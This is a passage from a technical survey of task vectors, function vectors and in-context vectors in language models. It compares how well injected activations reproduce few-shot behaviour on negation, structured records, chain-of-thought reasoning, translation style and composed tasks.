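| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |

Neither model finds the negation word more often than the rule "always answer 'not'" does. A vector that just made "not" the most likely output could therefore do well on this task, especially if most of the sentences that passed the filter contained "not". The 80–90% result doesn't show that the vector carries a procedure for finding negation words.

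The last-word task is the only scope task with a one-word answer, so it should distinguish between the two explanations that Yanaka and Yamamoto propose. The vector had little effect in GPT-J even on this task, which suggests that answer length doesn't fully explain the failure. But GPT-J answers only 24.5% of these queries correctly from the demonstrations, less than half the share it would get right by always repeating the last word of the sentence. It evidently hasn't learned the task, and its correct answers may come from lucky guesses and partial rules. The filter keeps those answers, but that doesn't make them a coherent task that the vector could convey.

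Qwen3 clearly beats the simple rule when it copies out the scope or puts brackets around it, so there is real performance for a vector to recover. But these answers are many tokens long, so a low score could reflect the difficulty of sustaining a task over a long output. On the scope tasks, overwriting tended to work better than adding a function vector, as it did for single words on GPT-J.

### Which causes do the failures share?

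Case-swapping and categorization probably fail for the same reason. In both, different demonstrations show different parts of the rule, and the right answer depends on matching the query to the right part. Averaging the demonstrations obscures which part applies. If that is correct, the failure should disappear when all the demonstrations go in the same direction, and it mostly does in the one-way scores for letters, translations and verb forms. Categorization has no one-way version, because with only one category the answer would always be the same.

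Counting must fail for a different reason, since its demonstrations agree with one another. The likely difficulty is how much work remains after the model knows the rule. The same difficulty could affect negation, but the results can't establish this. GPT-J's few-shot scores are close to or below those of the simple rules, and on the two scope tasks where Qwen3 clearly beats the rule, the length of the answers could also explain a low score. A shortage of space in the vector could in principle explain all of these failures, but it is the least convincing explanation because a trained vector can hold nine tasks.

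A few experiments would distinguish the remaining explanations better than more extraction scores would. For case-swapping, an experimenter could extract a vector from the written instruction "swap the case of this letter", which has no demonstrations to blend. If that vector worked, the model would have a case-swapping procedure that one vector can trigger, and blending demonstrations would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. For counting, an experimenter could train one vector at the last token and, separately, a set of vectors that also covers the words in the list. If only the set worked, the single vector's position would be a more likely obstacle than its size.

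## What happens when the answer is long or takes several steps?

A single injected vector can often start a long answer correctly, but it doesn't always keep the model on task to the end. This seems to depend largely on whether the text so far shows the model what to do next. A sentence that begins in French will probably continue in French, but a record with several fields requires something new at each step, and one vector recovers very little in that case. Multi-step reasoning is harder to judge because researchers often report the gain over a zero-shot prompt without the few-shot score.

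### Injecting once or at every token

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each new token passes through all the layers. In the basic experiment, the researcher changes only one hidden state, at the last token of the prompt, but this still affects later tokens. The layers above the injection compute keys and values (the vectors that attention heads use to read from earlier tokens) from the altered state, so every later token can attend to it. The first word of the answer also remains in the text, and the model continues from it.

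The alternative is to add the vector again at every token the model writes:

h′_t = h_t + αv, for every generated token t

where h_t is the hidden state of token t at the chosen layer and α is the strength. Overwriting would be a poor choice here, since it would erase whatever the lower layers had computed about each new word.

Repeated injection keeps the task active, but its effects accumulate. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that each addition changes all the layers above it and the stored keys and values. Later tokens read those altered keys and values while receiving the vector themselves, so a strength that is harmless for one word can disrupt a long text.

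Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *CoT Vectors* that accuracy can depend sharply on injection strength. They added vectors at every token while Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved grade-school word problems. Without the vectors, the model answered 74.6% of the problems correctly. When they injected at all layers, a strength of 0.2 raised accuracy to 76.7%, but a strength of 0.5 reduced it to 14.5%.

A vector can also work at one position in the answer but not at the next. Kwon and colleagues tested this by extending their linear map, which uses the bare query's final hidden state to predict the change demonstrations would cause. They fitted the map either at the first answer token or at all of them, and injected its output either once or throughout the answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Translation and summarization scores measure overlap with a reference text, and the mathematics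 score is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Fitted at | Injected at | English to French | Summarization | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | – | 28.35 | 22.89 | 22.33 |
| First token | First token | 30.46 | 26.01 | 20.44 |
| Every token | Every token | 29.90 | 25.85 | 28.56 |
| First token | Every token | 17.17 | 20.99 | 1.56 |
| Few-shot | – | 35.68 | 36.12 | 49.67 |

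Applying the map fitted at the first token to the rest of the answer makes the output much worse, and on GSM8K almost no answers are correct. Presumably the map keeps pushing the model toward words that belong at the beginning.

The second row is more surprising because this method adds its vector to the final hidden state, which no later token can read. A single injection can therefore affect the rest of the answer only by changing the first token, yet it improves both translation and summarization, and by slightly more than fitting and injecting at every token does. Some of the benefit of demonstrations evidently comes from starting the answer well.

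*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports something similar for vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. At the last layer, the vector mostly makes the model more likely to open with words like "To" or "Step". In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, placing one of these words at the start of the answer recovered much of the vector's gain. The effect was smaller but consistent in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Vectors at middle layers also helped, often strongly, but the paper found no equally simple explanation for their effect.

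### Three thousand everyday instructions

In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) ran the largest test of single injection on varied tasks. They started with Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, and used a Qwen model to select instructions that would support at least 30 different examples. This excluded "What is the largest city on this continent?" because there are too few continents. Qwen models then wrote 30 or more input-output pairs for each of the 3,096 remaining instructions, which include classifying topics, rewriting sentences and translating documents.

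Tikhonov and colleagues drew eight random pairs ten times for each task, each time using seven as demonstrations and the eighth as the query. They injected each vector once, before the answer began, by overwriting a hidden state in Llama-3-8B, as Hendel and colleagues do. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so another language model scored each response from 0 to 10 for format and again for correctness.

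On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the vector worked best at layer 15, but its average correctness there was still below 3 out of 10, which is poor for a method that works so well on one-word tasks. The few-shot answers weren't perfect either, so this score isn't a recovery ratio. The paper shows the few-shot scores only as a distribution, without an average to compare against.

For each task, Tikhonov and colleagues plot how far the vector improves on zero-shot correctness (V − Z) and how far it falls short of few-shot correctness (F − V). These add up to the whole gap between zero-shot and few-shot correctness, so if the vector gains 6 points and falls 2 short, the gap closed is 0.75. They then give examples from the two ends of this plot, which show what success and failure look like but not how common each is.

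The successes include short answers. When asked to classify "World Cup football results" as technology, business, travel or sports, the model answered "Sports" with the vector, while its zero-shot answer began "A list of the". With the vector, the model also produced a complete French translation of a twelve-word sentence about a dystopian novel, so length alone is not the obstacle. This translation differed from the few-shot one only in its opening, "Ce livre" (this book) instead of "Le roman" (the novel). The researchers injected the vector before the first French word, and the model wrote the other eleven without their injecting the vector again.

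In one of the failures, the model was asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark". With few-shot examples, it labeled them as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal. With the vector, it just listed the three words in various orders. Another task was to mark the part of speech of each word in "We love to travel in the summer". The model did this with at least one mistake when given few-shot examples (it called "to" an adverb), but with the vector it repeated the sentence unchanged.

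Both failed tasks require the model to alternate between copying a word and labeling it. Once the model has copied "We", the output looks like the start of an ordinary copy, with no sign that a label should come next. A French sentence gives a much better clue about how to continue. This is my reading of a handful of examples, but the more controlled experiments below fit it well.

Format scores with the vector were consistently higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may have encoded that it had to choose among certain categories, but not what each one meant. That would resemble the failures on arbitrary labels in the previous section. But the scoring rules make the result hard to interpret. The judge's instructions were to give any category label a high format score, even a wrong one, and an answer with the right content will rarely have the wrong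 form. Almost any imperfect method would therefore score higher on format than on correctness. Comparing the gap closed on the two scores would show whether the vector preserves format better.

All these results come from one model and one automated judge. In the version published in July 2026 at a student workshop of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, Tikhonov and colleagues report the same main findings: a peak at a middle layer, large differences between tasks, and a need for several vectors on complex tasks.

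### A record with three fields

The claim about several vectors rests on a closer look at one task. Tikhonov and colleagues generated descriptions of cars for sale and had Llama-3-8B turn each into a short record in JSON, a common data format. The model had to pick three facts out of a description that also gave the price, engine, mileage and so on:

`{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`

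The fields always came in this order, and each prompt contained seven demonstrations. The experimenters first tested injections on single examples. At each token of the new record, they replaced the hidden state at layer 15 with the state from each token of the last demonstration's record in turn, and checked whether the model produced the right next token.

Injecting the state from the matching position in a demonstration worked. For example, when the last demonstration described a green F8 in Berlin, the state at the colon before "green" made the model write "red" for the new car, and the state at the colon before "Berlin" made it write the first part of "Sydney". These states, which Tikhonov and colleagues call sub-task vectors, evidently encoded an instruction such as "give the color", which the model then applied to the new description. In the example plotted in the paper, the state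 at the arrow, where researchers normally extract a task vector, did not produce even the opening brace.

They then measured the average probability of the right token over 100 pairs of prompts and new descriptions:

| Next token | No injection | One vector at the arrow | Sub-task vector at the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
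| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow changes no probability by more than 0.01. Sub-task vectors raise all six probabilities, but the increases for field names are weaker evidence than those for values. Every record has the same field names, so the model can get "color" right by copying what the state was about to produce in the demonstration. The dummy query solves this problem in the basic experiment. Copying a value from the demonstration would usually give the wrong color, so the rise from 0.02 to 0.61 for a value is more informative than the larger rise from 0.00 to 0.81 for a field name.

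The "no injection" column shows how much the earlier output helps. The model gives the right color a probability of only 0.02, but it gives the right city 0.54. By the time the model reaches the city, the record contains one complete field, which shows the model to fill each field with a word from the description. Tikhonov and colleagues give much the same explanation.

The last column uses six vectors, and the experimenter must know which position in the record each one belongs to, so it shouldn't count as a success for one injected vector. Even with six vectors, the chance of getting all six tokens right would be only about 0.12 if the six probabilities were independent. The comparison also lacks a few-shot score, so it doesn't show what fraction of few-shot performance the sub-task vectors recover.

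Tikhonov and colleagues consider whether the single vector fails because the information in it is buried in noise or because the model might hold some of that information elsewhere. They favor the second explanation, and the sub-task vectors do show that useful information exists at other tokens. The model also has little need to store the whole format at the arrow, because during a few-shot run it can attend to the demonstrations whenever it reaches a new field. But the experiment doesn't rule out that some single vector would work. It tests only extracted vectors at layer 15, a layer chosen for its average performance on other tasks, and extracted vectors can be far worse than learned ones at the same place. Nobody appears to have trained a vector at the arrow to produce the whole record.

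### Lists and chains of tasks

Li, Campbell and colleagues found a similar limit with simpler material. Besides the 14 short tasks described earlier, they tested ten tasks with longer answers and six that required a different operation on each item. They injected one vector, taken from the last colon of a prompt with eight demonstrations, let the model write the whole answer, and scored each word separately.

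| Kind of task | Example | How far one vector helped |
|---|---|---|
| Same operation three times | fall, everybody, intact → rise, nobody, broken | Later words to some extent |
| Reverse a list | donut, sad, who → who, sad, donut | Later words to some extent |
| Shift a list | piano, cougar, jackfruit → cougar, jackfruit, piano | Later words to some extent |
| Choose first, middle and last | dolphin, beyond, curtain, pillow, intuitive → dolphin, curtain, intuitive | First word only |
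| Different operations in turn | upper, Greece, artists → lower, Athens, artistes | Mostly the first word |

Accuracy with the vector was much lower than on the short tasks, and across a range of tasks it fell with each successive word. It fell especially steeply when the operation changed from one item to the next.

The differences between tasks make sense if the model uses its own output as a guide. Once it has turned "fall" into "rise", that pair serves as a demonstration of antonyms, and the model can treat "everybody" the same way. Turning "upper" into "lower" doesn't indicate that "Greece" calls for a capital city, and "dolphin" on its own doesn't show that the middle word comes next. Shifting a list is easier to continue because, after "cougar", the model only has to keep copying until the end.

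Some of the decline may come from accumulating errors, because a wrong first word gives the model a misleading start. An experimenter could check this by supplying the correct earlier words and measuring only the next one. The single vector also fails on the car records, which seem to provide such a test because the probability of a given field makes sense only if the earlier part of the record is in place.

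The limit doesn't depend on overwriting, since Li, Campbell and colleagues found the same pattern with function vectors on Qwen3.

To find the rest of the task information, they tested the commas that separate the answers in the mixed tasks. In the zero-shot run, they replaced the hidden state at a comma with the state from the matching comma in a few-shot prompt. Accuracy on the next answer was then between 19.8% and 45.5% across six Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. When they inserted the colon's vector at the comma instead, accuracy was never above 0.4%. The colon's vector probably made the model start on the first operation again, though the paper doesn't report what the wrong answers were.

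So the instruction for the second answer becomes usable at the comma just before it. That instruction doesn't last long, since accuracy on the remaining answers was at most 1.6% after the comma intervention. The sub-task vectors in the car records also worked at the token immediately before the relevant output.

Accuracy with the comma vectors, however, was still lower than when the same operation formed a task of its own. Li, Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model may need information from both the colon and the comma. They also found that the vector for a task such as antonyms can differ depending on whether the task stands alone or begins a longer chain. The colon's state may therefore reflect the wider task without being able to make the model carry out the later parts. Whether other tokens in the prompt hold transferable vectors is a separate question that bears on the one-vector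 bottleneck.

### Reasoning step by step

Few-shot prompts for mathematical problems usually show worked solutions, because models do better when they write out intermediate steps. This practice is called chain-of-thought prompting. A fixed vector can't contain the intermediate results for a new problem. At most, it can change how the model works through the problem, and the model must still do the calculation in the text it writes.

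Wu and colleagues tried to capture this way of working in what they call a CoT vector. They start with problems for which they have a full solution and a final answer. The model reads the question and answer with the solution between them, and then again without the solution. The extracted vector is the average difference between the two runs at the tokens of the final answer:

v = average over problems and answer tokens of [h(with solution) − h(without solution)]

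The learned version starts with the same two runs. Wu and colleagues insert a trainable vector into the run without the solution. They adjust it by gradient descent to bring the hidden states at the answer closer to those of the run with the solution and to make the right answer more probable. They used up to 3,000 training problems for three of the four test sets, but only 70 for the fourth, MMLU-Pro.

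At test time, Wu and colleagues add the vector at one layer at every step while the model writes its solution. They extract the vector from the state of a model that has already seen a finished solution, and it isn't obvious that such a state should help a model that is still working on the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best layer for each vector. MATH is a set of competition problems, which they split by difficulty, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

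| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH, easier | MATH, harder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero-shot | 74.6 | 69.9 | 47.9 | 33.2 |
| with extracted vector | 78.2 | 72.0 | 49.7 | 35.3 |
| with learned vector | 83.5 | 71.9 | 50.9 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zero-shot | 77.4 | 62.0 | 34.6 | 44.6 |
| with extracted vector | 78.6 | 63.2 | 35.7 | 45.5 |
| with learned vector | 78.2 | 63.8 | 36.4 | 46.2 |

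The zero-shot prompt already includes an instruction to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues also compare their vectors with LoRA fine-tuning, which averages slightly lower than the learned vectors. They don't compare them with a few-shot prompt containing worked solutions, so these figures show what a vector adds to an instruction, but not what fraction of few-shot performance it recovers.

Most of the gains are small. Llama gained 0.8 to 1.8 points, and with 1,000 test questions per set, the standard error of a single score is roughly 1.3 to 1.6 points. Wu and colleagues also chose the best layer after testing all of them, apparently on the same questions, which favors the vectors. Averaged over layers, the extracted vectors did worse than no vector.

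The learned vector's 8.9-point gain on GSM8K with Qwen is too large to dismiss in this way. But its average gain with the same model on the other three sets was 2.3 points, hardly more than the extracted vector's 2.0. Part of the GSM8K gain may have little to do with better reasoning. Wu and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens, and they show a problem on which the model without the vector got stuck in an endless loop. A vector that prevented such loops would raise accuracy even if it didn't improve the reasoning steps.

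### Why middle layers become unreliable

Researchers usually get the best results on one-word tasks by injecting at middle layers, but extracted chain-of-thought (CoT) vectors tend to work better at early and late layers. On GSM8K, the vector from layer 14 of Qwen reduced accuracy to 66.3%, more than eight points below the score without a vector.

The problem seems to be the vector taken from the middle layers rather than where it is injected. When Wu and colleagues injected the layer-6 vector at layer 14, accuracy was 75.3%. When they injected the layer-14 vector at layer 6, it fell to 63.8%. They attribute this to the middle layers' hidden states, which vary so much from problem to problem that their average would have no clear common direction. They also found that describing this variation took many more dimensions in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, which supports their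 explanation.

From this they infer that the model goes through three stages: understanding the problem in early layers, reasoning in the middle, and putting the result into words near the end. I find the explanation for bad averages more convincing than the division into stages. At layer 15, next to the harmful layer 14, the extracted vector raised accuracy to 77.6%. A boundary between broad stages can't easily explain an eleven-point difference between adjacent layers. The best layer also varied between test sets with no clear pattern.

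Learned vectors were steadier and worked best at the first layers. Adding more of them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, from 83.5% with one at the first layer to 76.1% with one at each of the first three. Extracted vectors push the model less strongly. Combining three of them at well-chosen layers gave 80.1%, higher than the reported accuracy for any of those layers alone, but combining two at badly chosen layers gave 45.1%.

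### How much of the reasoning gain can a vector recover?

The most direct evidence comes from GSM8K, where the best version of Kwon and colleagues' linear map closed only 23% of the gap between the zero-shot prompt and a prompt with eight worked solutions. The map has an advantage over a single injected vector because it computes a new vector at every token. But it acts only on the model's final hidden state, and a vector at an earlier layer might do better.

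Belitsky and colleagues come closer to isolating what worked solutions contribute. They compare two few-shot prompts that use the same questions, but only one includes reasoning in its demonstrations, while the other gives just the final answers. They use the difference to compute changes to the keys and values at the prompt's last token, then apply these changes once, at every layer, before the model starts its answer. This avoids the accumulation that affects repeated injection, but it requires two vectors per layer, so it isn't a single-vector method.

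On GSM8K, their method changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.8 points in six small models. For comparison, they tested ordinary activation steering, which adds a vector throughout generation. It made little difference or lowered accuracy in five of the models, but raised Qwen2-0.5B from 17.4% to 23.8%. A chain-of-thought prompt brought that model to 24.9%, so steering recovered 85% of the prompt's gain. In most of the other models, the prompt added three points or less, so a vector had little to recover. Their one-time method did better on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, with an average gain of 2.6 points.

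Later papers vary the source of the vectors and the tests. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts separate vectors for types of reasoning such as deduction and induction, and reports that they transfer to GSM8K to some extent. *RealControlBench* (2026) chooses its settings more soundly than *CoT Vectors*. It extracts a vector from 160 competition problems, uses 60 others to choose the layer and strength, and tests once on 280 more. It also tests on two other competitions without retuning. However, its vector is the difference between correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and the tested model's attempts, so it may capture GPT-5.1's style as well as whatever made the solutions correct. The vector is also not derived from few-shot prompts.

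*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) replaces the single vector with a separate one for each kind of reasoning step, such as restating the problem, calculating or breaking the problem into parts, and applies them to only a fraction of the tokens. The mix of vectors depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, nearly all the injections used one of two vectors, for restating the problem or for commenting on the model's own thinking. In Qwen2.5-32B, the three most common vectors accounted for only 55% of injections. As with the car records, each vector has to be injected at the right point in the answer. Here, a small trained network sets the injection strength as the model writes.

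## How much of a change in style or behavior is recovered?

In the closest comparison so far, on the styles of literary translators, one vector recovered between 70% and 117% of the change produced by example translations in the prompt. This figure warrants more caution than a recovered accuracy, because a change of style has no single right answer. For example, a rude sentence has many polite rewrites, and a good one has to stay polite throughout while keeping roughly the original meaning.

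Researchers therefore let the model write whole texts and use a classifier to measure the share that show the target trait. The gap closed is calculated as before, with accuracy replaced by S, which is either this share or the classifier's average probability for the trait.

But an experimenter can often raise S just by injecting more strongly. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models translating novels. Their own method boosts selected features of the hidden state. At very high strengths, their classifier rated the translations for some languages as almost certainly human, although many were incoherent. Measured by the gap closed, these translations would count as recovering far more than the prompt does.

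So S means little unless we also measure how much fluency and content the text has lost. Researchers often measure fluency with generation entropy, which is based on how varied the two- and three-word sequences are and falls when the model repeats itself. To measure content, they compare the meaning of the output with that of the source, or score a translation against a human reference. A fair test would choose the steering strength at which the steered text is as fluent and faithful as the few-shot text, then compare S.

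### How the in-context vector works

Sheng Liu and colleagues designed the in-context vector for changes of this kind. To make a model more polite, the procedure is:

1. Collect a few pairs (x_i, y_i), each with a rude sentence x_i and a polite rewrite y_i. Five pairs can be enough.
2. Run the model on each sentence separately. Save the last token's hidden state after every layer, and join these states into one long vector, h(x_i) or h(y_i).
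3. Subtract: Δ_i = h(y_i) − h(x_i).
4. Find the principal direction of the differences, which is the vector v of length 1 that maximizes Σ_i (Δ_i · v)².
5. Cut v back into one piece per layer, v_ℓ. As the model reads and writes, add λv_ℓ to the hidden state of every token at every layer, where λ is the strength.

Xiong and colleagues added the vector with λ = 0.1, then rescaled each hidden state to its original length. This stops the states from growing, though a large λ can still turn them in a harmful direction.

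Ordinary principal component analysis subtracts the average before finding the direction of greatest variation, but step 4 does not. Suppose the differences are (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number stands for politeness and the second for something irrelevant. The politeness value is the same in all four, so subtracting the average would remove it and leave only the irrelevant part. The sum in step 4 is 36 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so the method picks politeness. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets the same result by adding the negative of every difference, which makes the average zero. The paper also uses a simpler alternative, the plain average of the differences, which points in nearly the same direction when the differences are similar across pairs.

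### Two kinds of vector on the same tasks

Function vectors and in-context vectors each did well on the tasks their inventors chose, but those tasks had little in common. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested both on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. The paper calls function vectors "bottom-up" because they start from individual attention heads, and in-context vectors "top-down" because they start from the model's overall activity. Four tasks had exact answers: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalizing a word. The two behavioral tasks were detoxifying a sentence and answering a negative review with positive text.

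Function vectors were more accurate than in-context vectors on all four exact tasks, including when Brumley and colleagues placed the query in an ordinary sentence. In-context vectors did better on both behavioral tasks. The table gives results for one exact task and both behavioral tasks, with in-context vectors that Brumley and colleagues built from pairs in a question-and-answer format.

| Task and measure | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
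|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization: correct (%) | 28.8 | 97.1 | 66.5 |
| Capitalization: generation entropy | 3.23 | 3.26 | 3.21 |
| Detoxification: judged safe (%) | 67.2 | 40.5 | 96.2 |
| Detoxification: generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Sentiment: judged positive (%) | 23.8 | 15.4 | 86.5 |
| Sentiment: generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

The two high behavioral scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because Brumley and colleagues left repetitive outputs out of the scoring. Vectors built from pairs in this format could make a model's language break down. In examples from another model, Pythia 6.9B, the output was just "A:" or "However, the law" repeated. A vector's result was accepted as long as at least 60% of its outputs remained. In the worst case, only 0.6 × 96.2 = 58% of all the detoxification outputs would be both readable and safe, which is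 less than the 67% without any vector. The same calculation for sentiment gives 52%, still well above the 24% without a vector.

The scores also don't measure whether the content is preserved. Given a customer's complaint about a car rental company that refused to match a price, the steered model wrote about great deals and friendly staff. The classifier would count this as a success, although the output keeps nothing of the original except that it is a review.

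For their main behavioral results, Brumley and colleagues went back to plain pairs of sentences. This made the text much more fluent and the effect somewhat weaker, but in-context vectors still outperformed function vectors. On sentiment, one set of demonstrations could produce a vector that worked well and another a vector that hardly worked at all, even at the same strength and with the same number of pairs.

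The comparison favors in-context vectors in one way, because Brumley and colleagues tuned their strength and number of pairs for each task but added function vectors at a fixed strength and layer. They kept the strength fixed because changing it produced incoherent text. When they moved the function vector from layer 11 to a middle layer, its average performance on behavioral tasks rose by 10%, and adding it at two middle layers raised performance by up to 21%. Both changes made it worse on the exact tasks. So function vectors carry some information about behavior, but the usual layer is a poor place to inject it.

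Brumley and colleagues report no few-shot scores for the two behavioral tasks, so we don't know how much of few-shot performance either method recovers on them.

### Why a method can succeed at one and fail at the other

A function vector combines the outputs of a few attention heads that help restore the right answer when the labels in the prompt's examples are shuffled. Brumley and colleagues found that these heads had a large effect on a capital-cities task and a small one on detoxification, and that function vectors worked best on tasks where the effect was large. They infer that a few heads may be enough for an exact task, while a broad behavior depends on more of the model.

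The small effect on detoxification could also come from the test, which shuffles the answers in the prompt. This destroys the rule when the task is naming capital cities. In detoxification, it only pairs each rude sentence with the wrong polite rewrite, so the prompt still shows the desired tone and there is little for any attention head to restore. Replacing the polite answers with rude ones would be a better way to find the heads that matter for tone.

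In-context vectors have nearly the opposite weakness. They come from finished texts, so they capture what the outputs have in common and the inputs lack. For a change in tone, such as making text polite, that is most of what the task requires, and adding the vector at every token keeps the text polite throughout. For naming a country's capital, the shared property is roughly "this is a city", which doesn't help the model choose between Tokyo and Lima. A function vector also stays the same across queries, but it comes from the point where the model is about to answer, and later layers can combine it with the country in the query.

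Xiong and colleagues found that in-context vectors can fail almost completely on simple tasks. They built all their vectors from the same eight demonstrations that they used in the few-shot prompt. When converting a string of letters to capitals, four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models scored 100% with the prompt, 87–95% with an ordinary task vector, and 0% with an in-context vector. When translating single words into French, they scored 66–71% with the prompt and at most 1.6% with the in-context vector. Tuning the in-context vector's strength on the word tasks didn't help. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the method fails because it adds the same vector at every position, although different positions have different functions.

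But the way the experimenter writes the pairs also matters. On capitalization, Brumley and colleagues found that an in-context vector made from plain pairs scored 25.9%, slightly worse than no vector. They then gave both texts in a pair the same question, followed by a random string in one and the right answer in the other. This raised accuracy to 66.5% with almost no loss of fluency, presumably because the shared question cancels in the subtraction and leaves a cleaner difference between answering correctly and answering at random. The in-context vector's failure on exact tasks therefore comes partly from how it is extracted, though even the improved version scored 31 points below the function vector.

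### The same examples as a vector or in the prompt

The translation experiment of Scalena and colleagues comes closest to measuring recovery for style. They used novels in seven languages, each with two published English translations, and asked three models to imitate one of the two translators. The few-shot prompt contained 20 paragraphs by that translator. The vector was the average difference in activations between 20 examples in the translator's style and 20 that the model wrote in its own default style, so it needed no further human examples. It isn't strictly an in-context vector, because it is an average and was added at only one layer.

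A classifier then estimated the probability that each output was written by the target translator, the other translator or a machine. The table gives the average probability for the target translator. The last column is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Zero-shot | With vector | 20 examples in the prompt | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
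| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.17 |

These figures are high, given that Scalena and colleagues took the vector's strength from earlier work without tuning it. But prompting produced better translations overall. On Comet, a standard measure of translation quality, the examples in the prompt raised the two larger models' scores from 0.71 and 0.70 to 0.73. With the vector, both scored 0.70, and the smallest model's score fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

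The prompt also seems to have made the output more like human translation in general. In the larger Gemma model, it raised the probability of the *other* human translator from about 0.07 to 0.17, while the vector left it at about 0.08. The vector reproduced most of the shift toward one translator's style but little of the general shift toward human translation.

It is unclear how much of this a reader would notice. The classifiers told the three sources apart with 86% accuracy on average, but two people trying to distinguish human from machine translations of *Pinocchio* were right only about 60% of the time. Even with 20 examples in the prompt, the models' translations were far from passing for the target translator's. Prompting therefore had a modest effect, and the vector recovered most of it.

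A few-shot prompt is sometimes a weak baseline for style. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) reports that when the examples in a prompt were both informal and in a particular language, the model adopted the language and mostly ignored the informality. Zhang and colleagues found that adding two of a user's earlier texts to the prompt lowered one common score on three of six writing tasks. Their style vector beat the prompt on all six, but they built it from the user's entire history, so the result doesn't show how much of the two texts' effect a vector could recover.

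A prompt can also score too well. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, asked models to rewrite a text in the style of a given author. In one condition, they left a sample of the author's writing in the prompt. In another, they had the model paraphrase the sample with one aspect reversed at a time, such as its tone or its use of figurative language. They subtracted the hidden states of the paraphrases from those of the original and merged the differences into one direction per layer, which they injected across a block of layers. These are the results on Reddit posts:

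| Model and method | Style similarity | Meaning kept | Overlap with the author's sample | Length relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, sample in prompt | 0.849 | 0.293 | 0.591 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, vectors | 0.656 | 0.681 | 0.039 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, sample in prompt | 0.770 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, vectors | 0.665 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

When the sample was in the prompt, the models copied much of it, and their output was on average 14 to 23 times as long as the text they were supposed to rewrite. The copying raised the style score, but most of the source's meaning was lost, especially with Llama. Dividing the vectors' style score by the prompt's would therefore penalize the vectors for not copying.

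Tran and colleagues also tried prompts that had the model describe the author's style first, which greatly reduced the copying. With Llama, three such methods scored between 0.634 and 0.654 on style similarity, almost as high as the vectors. On a second style measure, the vectors had a clearer lead, scoring 0.676 against 0.583 for the best of the three. They give no score for a model with neither a sample nor a vector, so we can't calculate what fraction of the prompt's effect the vectors recovered.

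## Can vectors be added, and what do mixed demonstrations produce?

Adding and subtracting function vectors can produce a vector for a task that none of them was extracted from, but only for some tasks and models. When a prompt mixes demonstrations of several tasks, the model usually spreads its probability over those tasks' answers rather than combining the tasks into a new one.

Three claims about addition are easily confused. The first is that the vector from a ten-shot prompt is roughly the sum of ten contributions, one from each demonstration. The second is that a prompt showing two tasks makes both answers likely. The third and strongest is that adding the vectors for two tasks makes the model perform a new task that combines them. For example, given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task might be to name the capital of the first country ("Rome") and another to copy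 the last country ("France"). A model that mixes these tasks will sometimes answer "Rome" and sometimes "France", but only a model that combines them will answer "Paris", the capital of the last country.

### Arithmetic with function vectors

Todd and colleagues tested the strongest claim with lists like this one. They extracted function vectors for three tasks and calculated a vector for a fourth:

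Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

The subtraction matters. Suppose each vector is a sum of a part c that all the tasks share, a part s for which item to select, and a part r for what to do with it. Then the right side is

(c + s_last + r_copy) + (c + s_first + r_capital) − (c + s_first + r_copy) = c + s_last + r_capital

All the unwanted parts cancel, and c appears exactly once. If the vectors also contain parts specific to one combination, such as "first and capital", the cancellation is incomplete and the calculated vector may fail.

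They compared this composed vector with one extracted from demonstrations of the combined task, and with a ten-shot prompt for that task. Each cell below gives accuracy with the ten-shot prompt, the extracted vector and the composed vector, in that order. Unlike in their main experiments, they scored all queries, including those the model got wrong with demonstrations.

| Task on the last item of a list | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
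|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.32 / 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.91 / 0.94 |
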